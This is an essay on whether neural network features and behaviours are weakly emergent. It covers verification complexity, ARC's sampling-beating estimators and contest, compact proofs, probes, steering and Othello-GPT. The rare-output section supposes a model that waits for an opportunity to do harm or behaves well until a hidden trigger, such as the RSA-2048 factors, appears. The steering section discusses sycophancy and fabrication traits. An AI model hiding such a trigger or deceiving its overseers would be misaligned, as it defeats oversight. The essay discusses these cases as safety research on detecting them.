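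Any number of linear layers can be merged into one matrix in the same way. With 100 layers of 1,000 units each, a forward pass takes 100 million multiplications, while applying the merged matrix takes only 1 million. But merging the layers by the standard method takes 99 billion multiplications, so it reduces the total only for more than 1,000 inputs. Whether merging counts as a shortcut therefore depends on whether the question is about one input or many.

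ReLUs prevent this collapse, though not completely. On any input, each ReLU is either on (passing its input along) or off. Once we know which ones are on, the network is linear again (apart from added constants) and reduces to a single matrix. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, each with its own matrix. For 300 units, that is up to about $10^{90}$ patterns.

This number can be very misleading. Two ReLUs have four conceivable patterns, but in

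$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

they are never both on, because $x$ and $-x$ can't both be positive. For positive $x$ the sum is $x$, for negative $x$ it is $-x$, and at zero it is zero, which completes the derivation. With a minus sign between the two terms, the result is simply $x$, so the ReLUs have no overall effect. Katz and colleagues use a two-unit network with this property as their running example.

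Counting patterns measures the length of the most naive derivation, but a much shorter one can exist even when a huge number of patterns actually occur. For example, suppose each of 150 inputs has its own pair of ReLUs, and the network adds up the outputs of all 300 units to compute $|x_1| + \dots + |x_{150}|$. At least $2^{150}$ patterns occur, one for each combination of positive and negative inputs, yet it takes one line to prove that the output is never negative, or that it never exceeds 150 if all the inputs lie between −1 and 1.

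### What complexity theory proves

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide, for a given ReLU network and given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, whether any input meets all the conditions. One forward pass is enough to check a proposed input. But if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can efficiently decide the question for every ReLU network.

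The proof builds logic puzzles into networks. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

outputs 0 if all three of its inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise, so it computes "$q_1$ or $q_2$ or $q_3$". To handle "not $x$", one feeds in $1 - x$. A puzzle with 50 clauses of this form gets 50 such units, and the network adds up their outputs. (A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) The sum can reach 50 only if some assignment makes every clause true. A fast method for finding out whether it can would therefore solve every puzzle of this type, and these puzzles are a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

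The theorem covers hidden features as well as outputs, because a network cut off at a hidden layer is still a network, and reading out a feature along a direction is a linear operation. It doesn't directly cover properties like being in French, which nobody can write as a few linear conditions on the input.

Real networks can be much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested their algorithm, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each has 300 ReLUs and outputs either a turn or "clear of conflict", which means keeping to the present course. The algorithm works with whole ranges of values, allows some ReLU equations to fail temporarily, and repairs them later. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the key idea is to delay splitting a ReLU into its on and off cases for as long as possible.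 Many ReLUs never needed splitting. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the networks will always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

The inputs to these networks are real numbers, so there are infinitely many of them and no series of forward passes could have established this. People derived facts about all the inputs in a certain range from the parameters of trained networks, without simulating the inputs one by one. The result is modest, since GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons in its MLP layers alone, but it shows that such facts are not always weakly emergent.

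Finding the parts of a network that are responsible for a behaviour can also be hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons. A circuit is sufficient for an input if, run alone, it gives the same output as the whole network. Deciding whether an MLP has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. In a network of 300 neurons, there are about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ sets of ten to consider. If the circuit has to match the network on all inputs, the problem belongs to a class that most experts believe is harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

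Adolfi and colleagues also found useful problems that are easy. One is to find the neurons whose activations are above a threshold on every input in one list and below it on every input in another. Another is to find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one indispensable neuron. One can do this by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. They suspect that popular methods of finding circuits mostly solve this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits they find often contain superfluous neurons or fail on new inputs.

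None of these theorems shows that a particular trained network lacks a shortcut. Hardness in this sense describes how the work grows across an infinite family of networks, so it isn't defined for a single one. Similarly, Conway's proof that a universal computer can be built in Life doesn't show that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut. The networks in the proofs are also artificial, and the proofs don't show that gradient descent produces anything similar. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have some structure that makes the problems easier, but they think the evidence so far is against this. The collision-avoidance networks are evidence for such structure, though for a different problem. Whether trained networks have it seems to be an open empirical question.

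Another mismatch is that these theorems are about finding answers, whereas weak emergence depends on which derivations exist. Suppose someone claims that no input makes a certain feature exceed 5. If the claim is false, one input and one forward pass are enough to refute it, however hard that input is to find. But unless NP = coNP, which few experts expect, no proof system can give every true claim of this kind a proof that stays reasonably short as networks grow. This is the closest that complexity theory comes to establishing weak emergence in neural networks, but it doesn't identify any individual network as an example.

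### Composition from layer to layer

The philosopher Paul Humphreys has a different reason to doubt that features are emergent. His *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks* calls a phenomenon conceptually emergent if people need a new way of representing it to understand it. He argues that image-recognition networks compose later representations from earlier ones, which "undermines the original sense that emergent processes are occurring". That sense came from each layer having its own representations while depending on the layer before. His evidence is work from 2013 in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus mapped the representations in each layer back to pixels. The first layer represented edges, the next represented combinations of edges, and so on up to a classification of the whole image.

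The argument works well against the idea that features appear mysteriously, but it is weaker as an argument that they are easy to derive, since every state in the Game of Life is also built from the one before. Composition makes a derivation shorter only if the later features depend on the earlier features alone. If a corner detector's response depends only on where the edges are, we can derive it without the first layer's weights. If it also depends on faint activations that "edge" doesn't capture, we need those weights. Humphreys raises two related doubts. The neat pictures might be an artefact of the mapping, and covering part of an object can make a network fail suddenly, which suggests that its parts combine less reliably than the meanings of words do.

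### Sensitivity to the initial weights

The best-developed argument for weak emergence is about training. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites Bedau and suggests that the abilities of language models are weakly emergent from the learning process. In Havlík's view, a network's dynamics are so complex that nobody can derive its abilities without training it. Havlík therefore prefers "realisation" to "simulation", which makes sense because simulating a training run in full means training a network.

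Havlík argues largely from two facts. Networks are nonlinear, since otherwise their layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. Havlík quotes a 2021 finding by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen that changing a single initial weight by about $10^{-10}$ can have the same effect as choosing new values for all of them.

Sensitivity doesn't rule out a shortcut. Suppose we take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Starting from 0.1, the sequence goes 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. If we start $10^{-10}$ higher, the gap doubles at each step, and after 32 steps the two sequences are at 0.6 and about 0.03. Yet the value after $n$ steps is the fractional part of $2^n x$, so we can calculate that starting from 0.1 gives 0.6 after 1,000 steps without going through them. Sensitivity isn't necessary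 for weak emergence either. According to Bedau, chaos is one source of weak emergence, but weak emergence is also common in complex systems without the mechanisms that produce chaos.

We can also infer little about features from this finding. If a tiny change is equivalent to a fresh random start, it will destroy only features that depend on the random start. Curve detectors recur across vision networks, so they should survive the change. We may be able to predict that they will appear without being able to predict the exact parameters that implement them.

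Nonlinearity isn't decisive either, because there are nonlinear training processes that researchers have solved exactly. Simon and colleagues discuss deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. The output is linear in the input, but because the layers' weights multiply one another, training is nonlinear. In the simplest case, the output is $w_2 w_1 x$ and the right answer is $sx$. Suppose the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the two weights start out equal. If the training steps are very small, the product $a = w_1 w_2$ obeys

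$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/a_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value and $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. With $a_0 = 0.001$, a network with $s = 3$ has learned half of its task at $t = 1.33$, and one with $s = 1$ at $t = 3.45$. In both cases almost nothing happens for a while and then learning is fairly sudden. The formula gives the timing without any simulation of the steps.

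In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the training of larger deep linear networks can split into independent equations of this type, one for each component of the task, with the network learning the strongest components first. This requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitable initial weights.

There is another shortcut for very wide networks with ReLUs or other nonlinearities. If their initial weights are scaled in a certain way, each parameter barely changes during training, although the output changes a lot. Simon and colleagues explain that kernel ridge regression, a standard formula from statistics, then gives the trained network's predictions directly, provided the loss is squared error and the training steps are small. But the activations also barely change, so in the limit where the formula is exact, the network has no learned features to derive.

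Wide networks do learn features under a different scaling, but their training is then much harder to solve. Researchers have solved special cases, including networks that learn modular arithmetic and simplified models of attention, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each covers only part of the behaviour and that no unified framework exists. Many features of large language models are therefore plausibly weakly emergent from training, as Havlík suggests. The evidence is mainly that nobody has found a shortcut, and it is weaker than the evidence for the R pentomino because researchers are still finding new cases they can solve.

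## Predicting a network's behaviour from its parameters without running it

Peter Park argued in 2022, by analogy with ecology, that there is no shortcut for predicting what a complex AI agent will do. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without simulating the years between, but ecologists have no comparable way to predict what an invasive species will do to a forest, because the outcome depends on a long chain of local interactions. Park thinks large neural networks are more like forests than planets in this respect, and so are probably computationally irreducible. If so, the most efficient way to predict an agent's behaviour in some environment would be to run it in exactly that environment, and access to its internal data would not provide a faster method. Park does allow that coarse models can make some reliable predictions. For example, Fisher's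 principle correctly predicts that most species have about as many male as female offspring, but little else about them.

Networks are much easier to inspect than brains, but Park thinks this would speed up the work only moderately, because networks would still be irreducible. The analogy doesn't establish that they are irreducible, however. The causes Park takes from ecology, such as organisms creating new niches, mostly concern interaction with an environment and have little bearing on what a network computes from a given input. Running an agent once shows only what it does on that occasion, but people often want an average or a probability over many inputs. In that case, "running it" means sampling, which takes a known amount of compute, so researchers can measure whether any other method is more efficient.

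### The accuracy of sampling

Consider a single ReLU whose input $z$ follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = \int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

The integral gives the exact answer in one line. Someone who doesn't know it can draw 100 values of $z$, apply the ReLU to each and average the results. A single output has a standard deviation of 0.584, so the average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.058, and an estimate of 0.34 or 0.46 would not be unusual. The standard error varies inversely with the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to 0.001 takes about 340,000 samples.

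Nobody has a formula like this for the average output of a deep network. But an approximate method could be useful if it were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation.

### The matching sampling principle

Finding such methods is the main goal of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the conjecture, every network architecture has an estimator, an algorithm that takes a network's parameters $\theta$ together with an "explanation" of their structure. The explanation can be at most a constant factor longer than the parameters. The estimator can use about as much computing time as $1/\varepsilon^2$ forward passes, and its error must be no worse than that of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples:

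$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\Big].$$

Here $M_\theta(c,x)$ is the network's output, $x$ is the part of the input being averaged over, and $c$ is a random context that varies the question. Without the context, the explanation could contain the answer. For a single ReLU and $1/\varepsilon^2 = 100$, the right-hand side is $0.01 \times 0.341$, and its square root is the standard error of 0.058.

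The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the idea is that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure, whereas sampling generalises from cases. Suppose a function of $n$ bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would estimate its average as 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation suggests only that the average is 0 would return $100/2^n$, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs to the rest. Bedau similarly does not count a generalisation from past runs as a step in a derivation.

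A mechanistic estimator may still run the network sometimes. For example, if only the first ten of a circuit's hundred input bits affect its output, and the explanation includes this fact, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations of those ten bits.

ARC believes the conjecture because if an average differs from a naive estimate by more than chance would explain, some structure must be responsible. An estimator given a description of that structure should do no worse than one that samples inputs at random.

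So far the principle requires only that a good explanation exist. A second version also requires that an algorithm be able to find it. For any procedure that trains the network, a companion procedure given the same random choices should be able to build the explanation alongside the network, in roughly the same time. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) puts a similar condition on the general conjecture, which is that a mechanistic method can match any other if it has the training trajectory, or whatever other process selected the parameters.

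This condition makes the conjecture much weaker. Suppose someone generates millions of random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network's structure may not explain the high average, but a record of the search would. So the conjecture doesn't imply that someone with only the trained parameters can beat sampling.

ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations, which could be as large as the network and just as hard to read. An estimator could therefore succeed completely without anyone learning what the network's features are.

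### Passing a distribution through the layers

Wu and colleagues at ARC studied MLPs whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width of the layers. They tried to estimate a network's average output over standard normal inputs. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network, so its estimate is specific to that network rather than an average across random networks.

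A forward pass carries one input's activations from layer to layer. Cumulant propagation, the method that Wu and colleagues use, instead carries cumulants, which summarize how the activations are distributed over all inputs. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations' distribution departs from one. The user chooses a maximum order $K$, and the algorithm ignores most cumulants above that order.

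The steps are easiest to follow in a tiny network, with $K = 2$. Let

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2, \qquad u = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),$$

and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$.

The inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0. Multiplying by weights changes cumulants in a simple, exact way, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ also have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. The ReLUs are harder. Each one's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, by the integral above and a similar one. To find the covariance between the two outputs, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which rewrites the ReLU as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another when the input is normal. For inputs with correlation $\rho$, this gives

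$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \frac{\rho^4}{48\pi} + \dots$$

With $\rho = 0.6$, the first three terms are 0.1500, 0.0286 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.1795; the exact value is 0.1796. The variable $u$ therefore has mean 0 and variance $0.341 + 0.341 - 2 \times 0.180 \approx 0.322$. If $u$ were normal, the average output would be $\sqrt{0.322} \times 0.399 \approx 0.227$.

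The true average is 0.178, so the estimate is 27% too high. The error comes from treating $u$ as normal. On about 35% of inputs both ReLUs are off and $u$ is exactly zero, which would almost never happen if $u$ were normal.

Higher-order cumulants can correct for departures from a normal distribution. Wide networks need less correction because each neuron adds up contributions from hundreds of others, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to normal. The Hermite series also converges faster in wide networks. At width 256, two different neurons typically have a correlation of around 1/16, which makes the second term 2% of the first.

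However, a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1, so cutting the series short causes an error in its variance that remains however wide the network is. The algorithm therefore uses a separate, more accurate method for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, and for odd $K$ it also tracks one extra total of order $K+1$. When Wu and colleagues left out these two adjustments, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes such details as essential. The general method dates from 2022, but ARC worked out the details only after it set out to outperform sampling.

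### Width helps and depth hurts

The main theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers and growing width $n$, when the target for the mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, is at most of order $1/n^2$. Sampling then takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach the target, while the best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. This version stores the third- and higher-order cumulants in a factorised form, because a full table of third-order cumulants at width 256 has almost 17 million entries. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it. The theorem also bounds the error only on average over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for any single network.

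The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers and $K$ from 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with averages over $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) samples. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. In narrow networks, increasing $K$ sometimes made the estimates worse.

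Depth is a problem because each layer's approximation errors feed into the next layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers. If so, doubling the depth could multiply the error by 16 when $K = 4$. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can keep up with sampling as depth increases without limit. The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than time, and some minor operations take up most of the current code's running time.

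### Rare outputs

ARC is most interested in outputs that are too rare to show up in samples, such as a dangerous action that an AI system takes once in a billion conversations. If such an event never occurs in 10,000 samples, sampling can't distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a trillion. Knowing the network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

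The first tests on language models were less encouraging for ARC's approach. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often a given token would be the top choice of transformers with one, two and four layers, for tokens where this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. One group of methods fitted a simple distribution to the model's activations and extrapolated to the rare cases. Another used importance sampling, which picks inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that selection. Importance sampling performed better, though Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* notes that the methods that used the model's internals still beat naive sampling.

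Cumulant propagation did better on random MLPs. Wilson Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the final ReLUs with thresholds that output 1 only if their input exceeds 3. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. That many samples would have less than a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million event. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, and it still beat the alternatives for events almost 100 times rarer.

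### The white-box estimation contest

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to find better methods. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. Any method is allowed, including sampling. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget that the program uses, with a minimum share so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute.

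The contest's warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide and 8 layers deep. Phase 1 kept the width but increased the depth to 32 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The compute budget was enough for about 65,000 forward passes. At this depth, sampling mostly beat analytic estimation. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports that one entrant's sampler scored 23 times better than the same entrant's analytic estimator.

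The successful samplers imposed some structure on their random inputs. Many chose directions spread evenly through the input space and paired each input with its negative so that some errors would cancel. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed the entrants' own reports. One team cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77%, but the result was still about eight times worse than sampling from evenly spread directions. Another participant found that even a method given the true means and covariances at every layer would have come only about fifth. The survey is incomplete because the leading entrant's method was unpublished, and the organisers had removed two higher-scoring entries whose accuracy no published technique could explain.

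jamesrahenry also measured how deep a network has to be before a basic analytic estimator loses to plain sampling. The crossover came before 24 layers at width 64, but not until at least 48 at width 1,024. At the Phase 1 dimensions the two methods were about equal. Sampling had only 512 samples in that comparison, however, and a larger budget favours it, because more samples always reduce its error while an analytic estimator is stuck with its approximations unless it moves to a higher order.

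For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). This evidently worked. In September, the participant 504aldo described in *Everything we tried* an entry then ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard. It used third-order cumulant propagation and scored about 200 times better than sampling. The version in Wu and colleagues' paper would have needed almost four times the budget, so much of the work went into reducing the computation required. The AI model Claude wrote all the code.

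Part of 504aldo's improvement came from measurement rather than deduction. Fourth-order cumulants took too much computation to track, but measurements on a few networks showed that the part that mattered was nearly proportional to the covariances, with one constant for each layer. Using fitted constants in place of the full calculation halved the error. 504aldo doesn't know why the rule holds. The rule resembles the law of collapse in 3-3 Life, which people can learn by watching but have not derived. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) place less value on methods that rely heavily on fitted constants or sampling, since the purpose of the contest is to find mechanistic ideas.

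The contest results support the view, based on the theorem, that analytic methods perform best when networks are wide enough relative to their depth. The organisers chose the Phase 2 dimensions with this in mind, so the 200-fold advantage doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem of depth.

### From random networks to trained ones

These methods may not work on GPT-2 small, even though its width and depth seem suitable, because it is a transformer and its weights are not random. Training adjusts weights together, which can create the kind of dependence between neurons that the approximations ignore. ARC has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even there, because the largest cumulants may no longer be the low-order ones. Its alternative is to record certain summary quantities during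 training and pass them to the estimator as the explanation. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on this but no complete solution.

There are some signs that the methods still work after a little training. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent on the estimated error to train a small network to imitate a random one, without using any samples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They also cite 2022 work by Kirsten Fischer and colleagues, who used only means and covariances to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. For larger trained models, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder, but they leave the details to future work.

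A former ARC researcher, writing before the 2026 results, doubted that estimating low probabilities would ever work for real language models. One example was estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a death threat. A story could reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways, and the researcher saw no way to add up their probabilities. The distribution of inputs is also hard to account for. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt has three rare properties, and each appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts, multiplying the frequencies gives $8 \times 10^{-12}$. That estimate is too low if the properties tend to occur together, as they may well do in real prompts, and it may be impossible to tell from the model how often they do.

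ARC replies that the estimates only have to reflect what the model itself "knows", rather than be accurate in an absolute sense, since a model waiting for an opportunity to do harm must have some idea of how to recognise one. The critic spent a year at ARC without finding out what "knows" means here, and thinks that extracting a model's explicit beliefs would be a different problem. The reply seems incomplete, because a model can also misbehave by accident in situations it has no expectations about, and people would want to know how often that happens.

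Another objection comes from an example by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2026 paper. A model might behave well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Any input distribution written in advance will give those factors negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be close to zero. ARC accepts that this case needs a more sophisticated method.

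The critic's complaint that ARC had few positive results is out of date, but the objections about real inputs and trained models still apply. Even ARC's executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

### Compact proofs

All these methods produce estimates. A proof gives certainty, but it may be very long or establish only a weak bound. For the network of 300 ReLUs that adds up the absolute values of 150 inputs, each between −1 and 1, checking every on/off pattern would prove that the output never exceeds 150, but the proof would be far too long to write out. Bounding each ReLU separately takes only 300 steps, but each ReLU can reach 1, so this proves only that the output never exceeds 300. Bounding the two ReLUs that compute each absolute value together proves the bound of 150 in 150 short steps.

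In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues studied the same trade-off in small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list. They proved lower bounds on how often the transformers were right. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all. Gross and colleagues devised 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, many of which used facts about the weights to avoid some of this checking, and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds, but the bounds loosened less when a proof relied on a more accurate account of how the network worked.

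The main obstacle was small, apparently random leftovers in the weights that no such account explained. A proof has to allow for the worst case. If 100 leftovers each contribute up to 0.1 in either direction, the worst case is a total of 10, although with random signs the total would typically be about 1. These allowances accumulate from one step of the computation to the next. ARC's methods avoid the problem by treating unexplained terms as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This makes the estimates much tighter, but it also means they aren't guaranteed.

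### Shortcuts across inputs but not across layers

Cumulant propagation goes through every layer in order, and the computation it needs grows with depth at least as fast as that of a forward pass. It therefore saves no computation in predicting what a network does with one input, but it does save computation across many inputs, because a single pass covers all of them approximately. Merging linear layers likewise saved computation only for questions about many inputs.

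Unlike Bedau's simulations, which track the state of every part, this method never computes the activations for individual inputs, though one could still call it a simulation because it applies each layer's rule in turn. It works because, in a wide random network, the low-order cumulants at one layer are nearly enough to predict those at the next, so they form an approximately self-contained high-level description. In the network with two hidden neurons, means and covariances were not enough, so the estimate was 27% too high.

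Whether a property is weakly emergent also depends on how accurately it must be derived. Bedau requires certainty, so the exact average output of a random ReLU network could still be weakly emergent. If a good approximation is enough, the average outputs of wide, fairly shallow random networks are not weakly emergent. Compact proofs meet Bedau's stricter standard because they can establish with certainty that a network is right on, for example, at least 90% of inputs, even when the true figure is higher. They therefore provide shortcuts to facts about the accuracy of a few small trained networks.

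Park's claim that running a system is the most efficient way to predict it is therefore false for some questions about some networks. It remains plausible for the case Park had in mind, a single long interaction between an agent and its environment. ARC expects random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step, to be much harder to predict without running them than MLPs are, partly because recurrent networks can carry out any computation.

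In principle, these methods could estimate some facts about features with very little computation. A feature's average value is the dot product of its direction with the vector of mean activations, which cumulant propagation estimates at every layer. But this requires already knowing the direction and having a mathematical description of the inputs. Such a description is easy to write for normally distributed numbers, but nobody has one for French text.

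## Identifying features from activations alone

Researchers usually find the direction for a feature such as "in French" by running the network on many inputs and looking for patterns in its activations. They don't need to know how the parameters produce these patterns, just as people can learn the law of collapse in 3-3 Life without deriving it from the rule. The main tools are probes, steering and sparse autoencoders.

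### Probes and steering

A linear probe for "in French" is trained on activation vectors from a few thousand passages, each labelled as French or not. Training chooses a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 if the passage with activation vector $h$ is in French and close to 0 if it isn't. The result is a direction, plus a measure of how accurately it classifies new passages. The network itself doesn't change.

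A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose two activations are both 1 for French text and 0 for all other text, and later layers read only the first. A probe can identify French text perfectly from the second activation, yet changing that activation would not affect the output.

Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, either. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, share one activation, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The best linear readout of $f_1$ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ is wrong only when both features are present, so it explains a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, or about 99% when $p$ is 1%.

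Steering tests whether a direction affects what the network does. One picks a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the network runs, and observes how the output changes. The direction can come from a probe or from the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used differences of this kind to control character traits in two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The traits included sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and a tendency to make up facts. They prompted each model to display a trait and then to avoid it, and subtracted the average activations for the second set of answers from the average for the first. Adding the resulting direction strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened it.

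The directions were also informative without steering. Chen and colleagues trained the models further on a range of datasets, some of which contained flawed answers. The more this training shifted the activations along a trait's direction, the more strongly the model tended to display that trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. People can use this high-level regularity without tracing any parameters. However, it is uncertain how widely it holds, and a large test in 2024 found that steering worked badly for many concepts.

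### The board inside Othello-GPT

Character traits are vague, so it is hard to check exactly what a direction for a trait represents. Board games avoid this problem. In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's pieces in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as D3, and the model learned to predict a legal next move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained on games with only three of the four possible opening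 moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with over 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

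*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe can do some computing itself, so the probe, rather than the model, might have worked out the board. The same type of probe failed on the untrained network, which is evidence against this, but that failure doesn't show how much of the computation the probe did.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced the change of labels mentioned earlier, from black and white to "mine" (the player about to move) and "theirs" (the opponent). Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate.

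The labels matter because a piece's colour depends on two facts, whose piece it is and whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let $t$ be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The piece is black exactly when $mt = 1$. On a plane with axes $m$ and $t$, black pieces are at two opposite corners of a square and white pieces at the other two, so no straight line separates them. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product $mt$. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were therefore probably computing this product themselves, but the model had already done the harder work of determining whose piece was on each square.

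Nanda and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity with an example from physics. If a network computing gravitational forces had a neuron whose activation equaled the square of a distance, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second description may be more natural for the network, since Newton's law uses the square.

### Editing the board

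To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues picked a square and changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different piece there. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the model's top $N$ predictions, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

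Li and colleagues used repeated gradient steps for each edit, whereas Nanda and colleagues added a direction to the residual stream at each layer. Adding "mine" or "theirs" to flip a piece reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding "empty" to remove a piece reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Edits generally have to cover several layers, because later layers can restore the original piece.

These experiments are good evidence that the board has explanatory autonomy in this model. Someone who knows the board and the rules of Othello can predict how the output will change after an edit, without looking at any weights. The prediction holds even for impossible boards, which never appeared in training.

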